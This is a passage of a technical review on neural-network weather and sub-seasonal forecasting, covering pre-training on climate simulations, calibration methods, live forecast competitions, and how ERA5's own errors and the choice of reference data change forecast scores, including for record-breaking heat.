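The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project began in 1995 as a comparison of a few early climate models that linked the atmosphere to the ocean. Its sixth round, CMIP6, includes simulations from more than 100 models by more than 50 research groups, according to *Climate Model Driven Seasonal Forecasting Approach with Deep Learning* (Unal, Asan and colleagues, 2023). The groups run their models under agreed conditions so that the results are comparable. In the historical experiment, each model simulates the years 1850 to 2014, which gives 1,980 monthly maps per run. Nine runs give 17,820 maps, about 30 times as many as ERA5 has since 1973.

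A historical run doesn't start from observed weather, so its March 1994 is a plausible March for the climate of that decade but doesn't match the real one. A network can learn from the run how one month tends to lead to the next, but not how far off a physics-based forecast usually is, because the simulated month has no real outcome to compare with.

Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the network learns from the simulations. In fine-tuning, it continues training on the much smaller set of ERA5 maps, which adapts it to the real climate.

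An early experiment suggests that the benefit comes from the number of simulated years. In *ClimateLearn*, Nguyen, Jewik and colleagues (2023) trained the same network on ERA5 and on simulations from one CMIP6 model, and used it for ordinary weather forecasts up to ten days ahead. When both versions learned from 1979 to 2010, the simulation-trained network had a 20% larger error on ERA5's near-surface temperature (1.94 °C against 1.62 °C). When the team added the simulated years 1850 to 1978, making the simulated record five times as long, simulation-trained networks beat ERA5-trained ones on ERA5 at almost all lead times. The experiment didn't test calibration.

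Dang and Mamalakis (2026), in *SimCast-S2S*, made a similar comparison for rainfall in weeks three and four, using a diffusion network. They pre-trained it on 1,428 simulated years, from 28 runs of a single climate model (CESM2) covering 1950 to 2000, and fine-tuned it on 71 years of ERA5. On forecasts for 2021 to 2025, the network trained only on ERA5 had the largest average error. Training only on simulations lowered the error by 4%, and using both lowered it by 5%. The version trained on both was 1.5% better than ECMWF's physics ensemble. Simpler networks gained less from the simulations, and a small convolutional network did best when trained on ERA5 alone. A diffusion network probably needs more examples because it has to learn a whole distribution.

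Pre-training didn't make the forecasts calibrated. Both the diffusion network and ECMWF's ensemble had U-shaped PIT histograms and errors larger than their spread. The network was better calibrated than ECMWF's ensemble in the tropics but worse elsewhere.

### What a network may inherit

Some faults in the simulations do little harm. If a climate model is always 2 °C too cold over Siberia, the error is the same in January and February. A network trained on its output to forecast February from January can still learn the change between the two months, and give sensible forecasts from real January data.

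Faults in the simulated climate's behavior are more serious. If simulated cold spells last too long, the network learns the wrong link between one month and the next. If simulated months vary less than real ones, it learns too narrow a range of outcomes. Training on several climate models reduces the effect of any single model's faults, but not of the faults they share. Fine-tuning can correct some of this, but it relies on the same few hundred real maps that were too few to train on alone.

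### A monthly temperature network

Two papers by overlapping teams describe one network from pre-training through recalibration. In the 2023 paper, Unal and colleagues trained it to forecast next month's average temperature at every point of a global grid. The inputs were an elevation map and temperature maps from the last two months and from around the same time of year in the three years before. The network, a UNet++, compresses the maps in stages and then rebuilds a full map, with shortcuts that preserve detail.

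The team pre-trained the network on one historical run from each of nine CMIP6 models, fine-tuned it on ERA5 for 1973 to 2016, and tested it on 2016 to 2021. They trained it with a squared-error loss, so it learned to forecast the conditional mean and gave no estimate of its uncertainty.

The network's average error was 0.975 °C. Copying last month's temperature gave an error of 2.62 °C, but that is easy to beat because it ignores the change of season. The network also beat the average of the CMIP6 models in most regions, though not in North America. That average is also easy to beat, since free-running simulations contain no information about the current month. Unal and colleagues did not compare the network with the recent average for the same calendar month, a comparison that would show whether it has forecasting skill.

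Fine-tuning lowered the network's error only from 0.978 °C to 0.975 °C with the same inputs, and by an average of 1.7% across all 14 choices of input months that the team tried. The network therefore learned nearly all its skill from the simulations. The team also picked the best inputs using the test years, so 0.975 °C is probably slightly too low, although the leading choices differed by only a few hundredths of a degree.

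In winter, both the network and the CMIP6 average had their largest errors in Siberia and northern North America. Unal and colleagues attribute this to errors in the jet stream that the network inherited from the climate models. That is possible, but the pattern doesn't prove it, because winter temperatures in these regions vary a great deal from year to year and any forecast that stays near the average will have large errors there. The network's advantage over the CMIP6 average also shrank in months about 10 °C warmer or colder than normal, as one would expect of a network that forecasts the conditional mean.

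### Adding probabilities to the network

Asan, Akgül and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian UNet++ for Sub-seasonal Forecasting*, made three probabilistic versions of this network: one with Bayesian layers in place of the last three layers, one with 40% dropout, and one deep ensemble. They then adjusted each version with isotonic recalibration, which relabels the forecast's quantiles using past errors. In the table, sharpness is the average variance of the forecast distribution, so lower values are better in every column.

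| Version | Mean error before (°C) | Mean error after (°C) | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Sharpness before | Sharpness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.975 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Bayesian layers | 2.237 | 2.298 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.291 | 0.274 |
| Dropout | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.131 | 0.035 | 0.853 | 0.847 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.548 | 1.366 | 0.086 | 0.024 | 0.789 | 0.799 |

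Recalibration lowered the calibration error by more than 70% for dropout and the deep ensemble, and by about a third for the Bayesian version. It hardly changed sharpness. It also lowered the ensemble's mean error by 12%, because relabelling the quantiles moves the median, which removes part of any bias.

Asan and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian version is the best calibrated and the sharpest, but its mean error is more than twice that of the plain network and not far below the 2.62 °C error from copying last month's values. The CRPS scores accuracy and uncertainty together, and lower is better. The plain network makes a single forecast, so its CRPS equals its mean error, 0.975 °C. If the Bayesian version's errors follow a bell curve, its CRPS would be about 1.6 °C even with intervals of exactly the right width. A user would be better off with the plain network, even though it gives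 no uncertainty estimate.

The dropout version is a more sensible choice. It is almost as accurate as the plain network, and after recalibration its calibration error is not much larger than the ensemble's. The ensemble's error was 59% higher than that of a single network, which is odd because averaging several networks normally lowers the error. The versions were probably not equally well trained, so the table is weak evidence about which method works best in general.

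### Problems with the calibration results

Asan and colleagues report average coverage only for the Bayesian version. Before recalibration, its 90% intervals covered 98% of observations and its 50% intervals covered 66%. Afterwards they covered 91% and 63%. Recalibration fixed the 90% intervals, but the 50% intervals still covered far too many observations.

The calibration error may not measure calibration correctly. Kuleshov and colleagues square the gap between each stated probability and the observed frequency, but the formula that Asan and colleagues print has no square, so gaps of opposite sign cancel. For example, if a 50% interval covers 66% of observations and the misses are evenly split, 17% of observations fall below the 25% quantile and 83% fall below the 75% quantile. The gaps, +0.08 and −0.08, add up to zero. Under the printed formula, an unbiased forecast could have intervals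 of almost any width and still score almost perfectly. The missing square may only be a misprint. If so, the Bayesian version's 0.015 corresponds to a typical gap of 12 percentage points, which is not especially good.

The sharpness values are also hard to reconcile with the reported errors and coverage. A variance of 0.274 °C² gives a 90% interval of about ±0.9 °C. With an average error of 2.3 °C, that interval would cover roughly a quarter of observations, not 91%. Either the variances are in scaled units, or the coverage and the errors were calculated for different places.

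The team also recalibrated with data from the ERA5 months they had used for fine-tuning. As with WeatherNext 3, errors on training data are a poor guide to errors on new weather, so the corrected intervals may be too narrow. The Bayesian version's 91% coverage suggests that it was little affected. Asan and colleagues give no coverage for the other two, so the effect on them is unknown.

Finally, the test is small. With 116 test months, chance alone moves the coverage of a perfect 90% interval by about 5.5 percentage points either way. There were probably only 78 forecasts, because the network needs 38 earlier months of input before its first one. Coverage at one place on the north-west coast of America fits that number. Asan and colleagues found that 90% intervals there covered 98.72% of months before recalibration and 89.74% after, which is 77 and 70 out of 78. With 78 forecasts the margin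 is about 6.7 points, and it is wider if neighbouring months are correlated. Averaging over neighbouring places on the map narrows it only a little. The result for the 90% intervals is therefore compatible with anything from good calibration to moderate miscalibration. The 13-point excess at the 50% level is harder to put down to chance.

### Live forecasts for weeks three and four

Much stronger tests now exist for forecasts a few weeks ahead. In 2025, ECMWF launched the AI Weather Quest, a competition in which teams submit global forecasts every week, before anyone knows the outcome. The forecasts are for days 19 to 25 (week three) and days 26 to 32 (week four), and cover average temperature and total rainfall over land, and sea-level air pressure everywhere.

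For each place and time of year, the organisers divide the weather of the past 20 years into five equally likely categories, or quintiles, from coldest to warmest or driest to wettest. Teams state a probability for each category. A forecaster who knows only the past climate gives 20% to each, and this forecast, called climatology, is the baseline. The score for one forecast is

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{5}(F_k - O_k)^2$$

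Here $F_k$ is the forecast probability of the lowest $k$ categories combined, and $O_k$ is 1 if the outcome was in one of them and 0 if not. The ranked probability skill score (RPSS) is the fraction by which a forecast's average RPS is lower than climatology's. A perfect forecast scores 1, climatology scores 0, and a forecast worse than climatology has a negative score.

Even good forecasts have skill scores close to zero at this range. Climatology has an average RPS of 0.8, and a calibrated forecaster improves on it by the average of $\sum_k (F_k - k/5)^2$. The table uses this to translate skill into probabilities, assuming a calibrated forecaster whose probabilities tilt by the same amount every week towards whichever end of the distribution current conditions favour.

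| Skill score | Least likely end | Next | Middle | Next | Most likely end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.03 | 14% | 17% | 20% | 23% | 26% |
| 0.06 | 11% | 16% | 20% | 24% | 29% |
| 0.19 | 5% | 12% | 20% | 28% | 35% |

The formula also implies that a calibrated forecaster can't score below zero in the long run. A clearly negative score is evidence of miscalibration, after allowing for the penalty of about $1/M$ for an ensemble of $M$ members. With 51 members the penalty is about 0.02, which hardly matters at shorter lead times but can be as large as the skill at lead times of weeks to months.

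Part of the temperature skill in the competition is probably due to global warming. The categories are based on the past 20 years, so recent weeks fall in the warmest category more than 20% of the time. If the warming since the middle of that period is 0.3 standard deviations of weekly temperature, the true chance of the warmest category is 29%. A forecast that accounts for this warming but ignores current conditions scores about 0.05.

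### Why raw forecasts need correcting

Over several weeks, a forecasting model drifts from the real climate towards its own. *QuantWeather* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows this for FuXi-S2S, a Chinese network that forecasts up to 42 days ahead. The rainfall threshold for the wettest fifth of its forecasts is systematically lower than the threshold for the wettest fifth of real weeks. If a user applies the real threshold, the network will forecast very wet weeks too rarely.

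The standard remedy is to run the current model on dates from the past 20 years and use those reforecasts to define the categories. A forecast then counts as very wet if it is very wet compared with the reforecasts. This makes each category come up about 20% of the time, but it doesn't fix overconfidence. If wet weeks follow only 30% of the forecasts that give them a 50% chance, changing the thresholds may not close that gap.

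Reforecasts also take a lot of computing, and each model upgrade requires a new set. Chen and colleagues calculate that FuXi-S2S needs about 1.5 million seconds on one graphics processor to produce the reforecasts that a year of forecasts requires. Their own network, QuantWeather, learns the five probabilities directly from ERA5 and needs about 12,000 seconds for the year's forecasts.

### AIFS-SUBS

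ECMWF's network for this range, AIFS-SUBS, uses the same approach as AIFS ENS. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (*AIFS-SUBS*, 2026) trained it on the fair CRPS, using one-day steps instead of six-hour ones so that fewer errors accumulate. They also added more levels in the stratosphere, because changes there can affect the weather below for weeks.

The team trained the network without CMIP6. A network that steps forward one day at a time can learn from thousands of ERA5 maps. But data are scarce for the slow events that make forecasts weeks ahead possible, such as sudden stratospheric warmings, in which the winds around the winter pole break down. Only four occurred in the five years that the team held back for testing, 2007 to 2011. Forecasters usually test systems like this one on about 20 years, but each year held back leaves one less for training.

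In those five years, AIFS-SUBS was roughly as skilful as ECMWF's physics ensemble from week three onwards, though worse for tropical temperatures in weeks five and six. It was better at forecasting the cloud patterns of the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical storms that circles the globe, with useful skill out to 33 days compared with 25 for the ECMWF ensemble. Schloer and colleagues caution that this result rests on a small number of events. The test years also lie between two blocks of training years, so the network may have learned something about the climate of the test years from the years before and after them.

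The competition is a cleaner test. Over 29 weeks from August 2025 to February 2026, a version trained only on ERA5 scored slightly higher than the physics ensemble on average across the three variables. The physics ensemble was better for temperature, the two scored about the same for pressure, and the network was significantly better for rain in week three.

Ensemble size could explain part of the network's lead. AIFS-SUBS had 200 members, and Schloer and colleagues describe the physics ensemble as having 51, which would lower its skill by about 0.015 relative to AIFS-SUBS. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, count 101 members in ECMWF's forecasts since June 2023, which would reduce this disadvantage to about 0.005. They put the average skill of AIFS-SUBS in 2025 at 0.03, so even a difference of 0.005 matters.

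### MicroDuet

Guan and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, won the competition's first season, from September to November 2025, with a system that corrects forecasts made by a physics model. Entered as MicroDuet, it placed first for all three variables at both lead times, ahead of 34 teams, the physics models of six forecasting centres and three ECMWF networks. It also came first at both lead times in the following season, December to February.

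MicroDuet starts from ECMWF's physics ensemble. For some variables, a network called PoET first adjusts the ensemble members. Two simple statistical corrections then work on the probabilities themselves:

- One removes the average error. If the model has given the wettest category 28% on average at some place and time of year, and such weeks occurred 20% of the time, it subtracts 8 percentage points.
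- The other is a regression, fitted separately at each place, that combines the model's probability with recent observations and the long-term frequency.

MicroDuet averages the two results. The regression can correct overconfidence, which new thresholds can't. For example, if the regression gives the model's probability a weight of 0.4 and the long-term frequency a weight of 0.6, a forecast of 50% for a category that normally occurs 20% of the time becomes 32%.

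Unlike CMIP6 simulations, each reforecast starts from real conditions on a known date, so the method can compare it with what happened and learn the model's errors.

In tests on 2016 to 2024, ECMWF's raw probabilities for temperature and pressure scored below climatology, so they were miscalibrated. The standard correction with reforecasts raised the skill to between 0.06 and 0.11. Guan and colleagues' method raised this by a further 26% to 37% for temperature and 16% to 32% for pressure. For rain, the standard correction left almost no skill, while their method gave about 0.07. Their method also raised the average skill of AIFS-SUBS in 2025 from 0.03 to 0.06.

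In the live competition, the gap between MicroDuet and the centres was largest for rain. All six centres' corrected forecasts scored below climatology in the first season, while MicroDuet scored 0.06 to 0.07. In the table above, this is roughly the difference between giving the wettest category 20% and giving it 29%. For comparison, *Deep learning for post-processing global probabilistic forecasts on sub-seasonal time scales* (2023) reports an average skill of 0.031 for temperature and rain in weeks three to six, using three categories and past forecasts.

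Across the first two seasons, MicroDuet was the only entry significantly better than ECMWF's corrected physics forecasts for every variable and lead time. That result comes from only 26 weeks, none of them in the northern hemisphere's spring or summer. MicroDuet also did better in the tests on 2016 to 2024, which cover all times of year.

Guan and colleagues also report that their method forecast heavy rain before floods with 76% to 92% more skill than the raw ensemble. But they scored only the regions and weeks in which a flood occurred, so a method that gave heavy rain a higher probability everywhere would do well even if it raised many false alarms. Their global results for extreme rain don't have this problem, and they also show an improvement over the standard correction in 96% of grid cells.

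Skill is even lower at longer lead times. Chen and colleagues tested QuantWeather on rainfall in 2022, and in week six its skill was 0.030 globally and 0.048 over land. This was higher than the skill of both ECMWF's ensemble and FuXi-S2S, but with skill this low, its typical probabilities must have been close to 20% for each category.

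## ERA5 as the standard of truth

Most of the tests described so far scored forecasts against ERA5 or against HRES-fc0, the starting state of ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast. Both are estimates of past weather that combine observations with a physics model, rather than measurements. The same forecast can look calibrated against one and overconfident against the other.

### How ECMWF makes ERA5

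To produce ERA5, ECMWF uses one version of its weather model, introduced in March 2016, to reconstruct the weather of past decades. Keeping the version fixed prevents model upgrades from looking like changes in the climate. For each 12-hour window, from 09 to 21 UTC and from 21 to 09 UTC, the system takes a short forecast, called the background, from the previous analysis and adjusts it to fit the observations made in that window, allowing for the expected errors in both. This produces an hourly record of the atmosphere on a grid of about 31 km.

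ERA5 stays close to observations where they are plentiful and to the background, a physics model's forecast, where they are sparse. It is therefore weaker in its early decades, when there were fewer observations. The system took in about 0.75 million a day in 1979 and about 24 million in 2019 (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026, *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*).

According to ECMWF's documentation, ERA5's rainfall totals everywhere come only from short forecasts that start at 06 and 18 UTC. A network that scores well on ERA5 rain has therefore learned to imitate a short physics forecast, which may differ a lot from rain gauge measurements. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of neural-network weather and climate models, uses ERA5 as its reference but describes surface rain and some climate trends as poorly constrained by observations.

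ECMWF estimates the temperature two metres above the ground in a separate step:

1. Interpolate the background to each weather station, and correct the station's report for the difference in height between the station and the model's terrain, at 4.5 °C per kilometre.
2. Discard any station report that differs from the background by more than 7.5 °C.
3. At each grid point, add a weighted sum of the remaining differences at the 50 nearest stations.

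The weights depend on the assumed errors, which are 1.5 °C for the background and 2 °C for a station. For a single station, the weight at its own location is $1.5^2/(1.5^2+2^2)$, or 0.36, so a reading 5 °C warmer than the background raises ERA5 there by 1.8 °C. If five neighbouring stations all read 5 °C warmer, and the background's error is the same at all of them, ERA5 rises by about 3.7 °C.

ECMWF also publishes an estimate of ERA5's uncertainty, based on the spread of ten coarser versions of the analysis on a 63 km grid. It cautions that the spread shows where and when ERA5 is more or less certain, but not how large the error is, and that the spread generally leaves out systematic errors.

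### False warm mornings over Ethiopia

Christensen and colleagues found a systematic error of this kind while studying something else. They ran GraphCast, a Google neural network trained on ERA5 that produces a single forecast, for six hours from each ERA5 state of 2014 to 2016 and mapped the forecasts' differences from ERA5. On about 7% of days at 06 UTC, the forecast was several degrees colder than ERA5 over an area about 1,000 km wide, centred on Addis Ababa. The difference came from a jump in ERA5's temperatures on those mornings that GraphCast did not reproduce.

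The jumps come from the timing of station reports. Some Ethiopian stations often skip the 06 UTC report, at nine in the morning local time, and send one at noon instead. ECMWF's procedure considers reports up to three hours from the target time, so it compares a noon temperature with a nine o'clock background. The difference usually exceeds 7.5 °C, and the procedure discards the report, but when the difference is a little smaller, it uses the report. Because the region has few stations, and the errors in the cluster are in the same direction, the analysis becomes too warm over a large area.

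The published uncertainty, given as a spread, only partly reflects the error. At Addis Ababa, the spread was larger on days with larger errors, but only about half the size of the errors. On the worst tenth of days, the spread was 0.51 °C and the error was 3.0 °C.

GraphCast had mostly learned to ignore these faulty mornings. Its forecasts for that hour were 0.14 °C too warm on normal days, and starting from a faulty state made the forecast for 12 UTC only about 0.1 °C colder. These mornings would affect a calibration test more. If ERA5 is wrong by several degrees on 7% of mornings, even a perfect six-hour ensemble will miss ERA5's value on nearly all of those mornings, and its 90% intervals will cover only about 84% of ERA5's values overall.

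Christensen and colleagues found the same jumps in ECMWF's operational analysis, so also testing against that dataset would not reveal the jumps. They argue for caution throughout the tropics, where developers often promote neural networks as better than physics models but surface observations are sparse.

### Training, starting and scoring on one dataset

*Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) starts every forecast from ERA5 and scores it against ERA5, which is a common test design. If the network was also trained on ERA5, the same dataset supplies the training examples, the starting state and the reference for scoring.

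Testing a network against ERA5 does not reveal constant errors in ERA5 if the network was also trained on ERA5 and starts its forecasts from it. If ERA5 is always 2 °C too warm in some valley, the network starts 2 °C too warm, forecasts 2 °C too warm and is not penalised for the error. Pagano and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, give this as a reason to check networks against weather stations. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) acknowledges that scoring against ERA5 could favour networks trained on it, so it repeats part of its analysis with ECMWF's operational analysis.

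The starting state is also better than a real forecaster's. ERA5's state for 12 UTC draws on observations made as late as 21 UTC, because they fall in the same assimilation window. A forecast issued in the early afternoon can't use those later observations.

A live forecast also cannot start from ERA5, because its early release runs five days behind real time, according to ECMWF's *ERA5T reanalysis data now available for direct delivery to users* (2026). The network has to start from another analysis, and *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) warns that the mismatch with the training data can grow the longer a fixed network stays in use. The effect can be large, as in the 20% rise in AIFS's temperature errors under ECMWF's new analysis.

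A good calibration score from a test that uses only ERA5 data means that the network's spread matches its errors in predicting a later ERA5 state from an earlier one. A network that is overconfident in this test will almost certainly be more overconfident when compared with thermometer readings. But the score doesn't account for ERA5's own errors, or for the difference between a grid box and a particular place.

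### One year, three references

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested how much the choice of reference data affects forecast scores. They scored the same land temperature forecasts for 2022 against HRES-fc0, ERA5 and weather stations. The forecasts came from ECMWF's physics ensemble and from the operational versions of GenCast and FGN, which Google had fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational analyses.

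Both networks were well calibrated when evaluated against HRES-fc0, but the same forecasts were strongly overconfident when evaluated against ERA5, with spread-skill ratios close to the physics ensemble's.

Statistical correction was just as sensitive to the choice of reference data. Wessel and colleagues corrected the physics ensemble with EMOS, which adjusts a forecast's centre and spread using past errors. Scored against ERA5, the corrected ensemble beat both networks when they fitted EMOS to ERA5, but did no better than the raw ensemble when they fitted it to HRES-fc0.

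The two datasets differ even more on extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted a record-heat case whenever a grid cell's temperature exceeded its 1979–2017 ERA5 maximum for that month and hour. In 2022 the two datasets shared 317,268 such cases.

| | ERA5 | HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| Record-heat cases in 2022 | 622,799 | 795,818 |
| Share that are also records in the other dataset | 51% | 40% |
| Share of cases above the 90th percentile that the other dataset shares | 65% | 75% |

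Many of the unmatched records occurred on similar days and in nearby cells, so both datasets often show a heatwave but differ on exactly where it broke the record. This is partly because HRES has a finer grid, about 9 km compared with about 31 km for ERA5 (one sentence in the paper swaps the two). HRES-fc0 has many more records than ERA5 in mountains and along coasts.

Average differences between the datasets matter too, since the thresholds come from ERA5. Suppose July temperatures at one place and hour follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 °C. The highest temperature in 39 years would then be about 12.6 °C above average. A dataset that runs 1 °C warmer than ERA5 would exceed that threshold more than twice as often as ERA5, even with the same weather.

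HRES-fc0 doesn't always have more heat records than ERA5. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) counted heat records in 2022 on a much coarser 1.5° grid, with 1979–2021 as the baseline, and found 3,514 in HRES-fc0 and 5,129 in ERA5. A coarse grid averages away much of the mountain detail that adds records to HRES-fc0, which may explain part of the reversal.

Which system scored better depended on the reference. Against HRES-fc0, the two operational networks clearly beat the physics ensemble on heat extremes, including records. Against ERA5, most of that lead disappeared. For records forecast three days ahead, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score at 00 UTC and the networks had the better one at 12 UTC. The networks did worse against ERA5 mostly because of records that exist only in HRES-fc0. They gave these events higher probabilities than the physics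 ensemble did, which helps their score against HRES-fc0 but counts as a false alarm against ERA5.

Wessel and colleagues also tested 2020 forecasts from the research version of GenCast, which Google trained only on ERA5. The model clearly beat the physics ensemble when scored against ERA5, but did worst of all the systems against HRES-fc0.

Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same pattern for ordinary temperatures two days ahead. Against ERA5, all four networks they tested had a better CRPS than the physics ensemble. Against HRES-fc0, the three networks that were trained on ERA5 and started their forecasts from it scored 43% to 61% worse than the physics ensemble, while WeatherNext 2, the operational version of FGN, scored 31% better. A comparison between a network and a physics model is therefore weak evidence of which one predicts surface temperature better if only one of them has a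 connection to the reference.

Forecasts can instead be checked against weather stations, and Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 of them. They defined extremes from each station's history and compared its readings with the forecast for the nearest land grid cell. The operational networks again beat the physics ensemble. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead, and operational GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. When scored against HRES-fc0, WeatherNext 2's improvement three days ahead had been 24%, more than twice as large.

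Every system also scored worse against the stations than against the gridded reference. Between 50% and 52% of station records were hotter than every member of the networks' ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. With HRES-fc0 as the reference, at most 21% of records were hotter than every member of the networks' ensembles.

Wessel and colleagues consider HRES-fc0 more reliable than ERA5 because it has a finer grid, a newer model and more observations. The station results support this view, but the stations are not fully independent because ECMWF uses their reports in both datasets.

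### A grid box and a thermometer

A 31 km grid box covers nearly 1,000 square kilometres. It may contain a town, a hillside and a frost hollow, but ERA5 has only one temperature for all of them. If temperature falls by 4.5 °C per kilometre of height, height alone should make the temperature at a station 400 m above the average height of its box about 1.8 °C lower than the box's.

The mismatch also occurs in flat terrain. *DANRA* (2025) describes a kilometre-scale reconstruction of past weather for Denmark, which is flat but has a long coastline. Compared with measurements at Danish stations, its wind errors varied less than ERA5's. The test is fairly independent because the system doesn't use the stations' wind measurements directly.

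The mismatch makes a forecast that is perfectly calibrated for the box overconfident for the thermometer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the forecast's errors against the box average, and $\rho$ the standard deviation of the difference between the box and the thermometer. If the two are unrelated, and the ensemble has the correct spread $\sigma$ for the box, its spread-skill ratio at the station is

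$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\rho^2}}$$

The table shows the result for a mismatch of 1.5 °C, assuming bell curves and no bias.

| Forecast error for the box | Spread-skill ratio at the station | Coverage of 90% intervals at the station |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.55 | 64% |
| 1.5 °C | 0.71 | 76% |
| 3 °C | 0.89 | 86% |

The shortfall is worst at short lead times, when the forecast for the box is most accurate. The raw intervals are therefore less reliable for planning tonight than for planning next week.

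In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for an ensemble built from Aardvark Weather, a network that forecasts directly from observations. Aardvark estimates the current atmosphere from satellite, station, ship and balloon measurements, steps that estimate forward on a 1.5° grid, and converts the result into forecasts for individual stations. Aardvark makes single forecasts, so the team added random noise to the first stage and dropout to the second, then combined seven draws of each into 49 members.

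If a 49-member ensemble is calibrated, the value it is scored against falls outside the range of its members in 4% of cases. In 337 forecasts from 2018, scored against ERA5, this happened in 3.1% to 5.5% of cases at day one and 4.6% to 5.2% at day ten, depending on the variable, and the rank histograms were close to flat. At weather stations, the measured temperature fell outside the ensemble in 6% to 8% of cases, up to twice as often as it should have.

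The station figures come from a version that Almeida and colleagues trained further on station measurements, which raised its spread-skill ratio for temperature from 0.69–0.81 to 0.84–0.93. They report that training on ERA5 improved only the gridded forecasts, and training on station measurements improved only the station forecasts. They link the remaining overconfidence to the last stage, which converts gridded forecasts to station forecasts without randomness and so adds no spread for the difference between grid and station.

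Aardvark doesn't need an analysis to start from, but its first two training stages used targets from ERA5. ECMWF is bringing its own system of this kind, AI-DOP, into real-time use.

### Better references and corrected scores

Weather stations are the obvious check on ERA5, but they have limits. Pagano and colleagues used 32 months of American station data to compare a version of GraphCast with HRRR, a high-resolution physics model. Many stations had no long record, so the researchers took each station's threshold for extreme rain from ERA5. Stations are also scarce where ERA5 is weakest. Almeida and colleagues had about 60 stations for their checks in West Africa and about 30 in the Pacific.

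Satellite estimates can be used to check rain forecasts over the oceans and in regions without gauges. Satellites measure rain indirectly, from clouds and microwave signals, so the estimates contain errors, but a network can't have learned those errors from ERA5. The check works only if the network has not trained on satellite data. Asch and colleagues scored NeuralGCM's rain against satellite estimates, but the version they used had been fine-tuned on satellite rain, so their test was also partly circular.

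Another approach is to convert the forecast into what an instrument would measure. ECMWF's experimental ecPoint products multiply the forecast rain for a grid box by a range of factors to give a set of equally likely values for a gauge placed at random in the box. For temperature, the constant term in the EMOS variance has a similar effect when the forecaster fits it to station measurements.

Scores can also allow for errors in the reference. Suppose the reference shows a heat record with probability $r_0$ when none occurred, and misses one with probability $r_1$ when it did occur. For a forecast probability $p$ and a recorded outcome $o$ (1 or 0), the corrected Brier score that the statistician Christopher Ferro published in 2017 is

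$$(p-o)^2 + \frac{r_o\,(1-2o)(2p-1)}{1-r_0-r_1}$$

For example, let $r_0$ be 0.1 and $r_1$ be 0.3, and suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of a record that does occur. With a perfect reference, the Brier score would be 0.04. The faulty reference shows the record only 70% of the time, so the ordinary score averages 0.22. The corrected score is −0.26 when the reference shows the record and 0.74 when it doesn't, which averages 0.04. A single corrected score can be negative, so the corrected score is meaningful only as an average.

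The formula requires the reference's errors to be independent of the forecast, given the truth. Wessel and colleagues note that this condition generally fails for temperature thresholds, so they estimated separate error rates for ten ranges of forecast probability, though the resulting score is no longer proper. They treated ERA5 as the truth and HRES-fc0 as the faulty record, then the reverse, and the networks beat the physics ensemble in both cases.

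With ERA5 as the assumed truth, the corrected score estimates what the forecasts would have scored against ERA5. Wessel and colleagues also calculated that score directly, and the two results disagree. For records three days ahead, the direct calculation favoured the physics ensemble, while the corrected score favoured the networks. This may be because they used one set of error rates per month for the whole globe, although the datasets differ most in mountains and along coasts. The method also can't detect errors that both datasets share, such as the warm mornings in Ethiopia. The station results are stronger evidence for the networks' advantage.

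Christensen and colleagues also suggest that developers could use ERA5's published spread to give doubtful values less weight, both when they train networks and when they score them. Few do so now. This would help only partly, because in the Ethiopian case the spread rose far less than the error.

ERA5's successor, ERA6, should reduce some of these problems. It will have a grid spacing of about 14 km and use more and better observations. ECMWF expects to publish the first data, covering 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026). Until their developers retrain them, networks that learned from ERA5 will differ from the new reference in mountains and along coasts, much as they now differ from HRES-fc0.

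## Record-breaking weather

Neural networks learn from past weather, which contains no examples of weather more extreme than the existing records. The main evidence on whether they can forecast record-breaking events comes from the heat records of 2022, for which scores depended heavily on the reference dataset. Research groups have published opposite conclusions in 2026, largely because they disagree about how to test forecasts of rare events.

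### The case against the networks

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the first global test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For every land grid cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and counted any later value beyond these limits as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells.

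Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with three networks that make single forecasts: GraphCast from Google, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES, and all three networks had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The networks forecast too few records, and they underestimated heat records more when the temperature exceeded the previous record by a wider margin. The results were similar for 2018 and for operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather scored against HRES-fc0.

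Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The equations in a physics-based model have no such cap. Zhang and colleagues expected ensemble networks to have similar trouble because they train on the same data. In an interview for Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, an Uppsala University researcher who was not involved in the study, told Tandon that the three networks belong to an "older generation".

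### Why a forecast of the average falls short on record days

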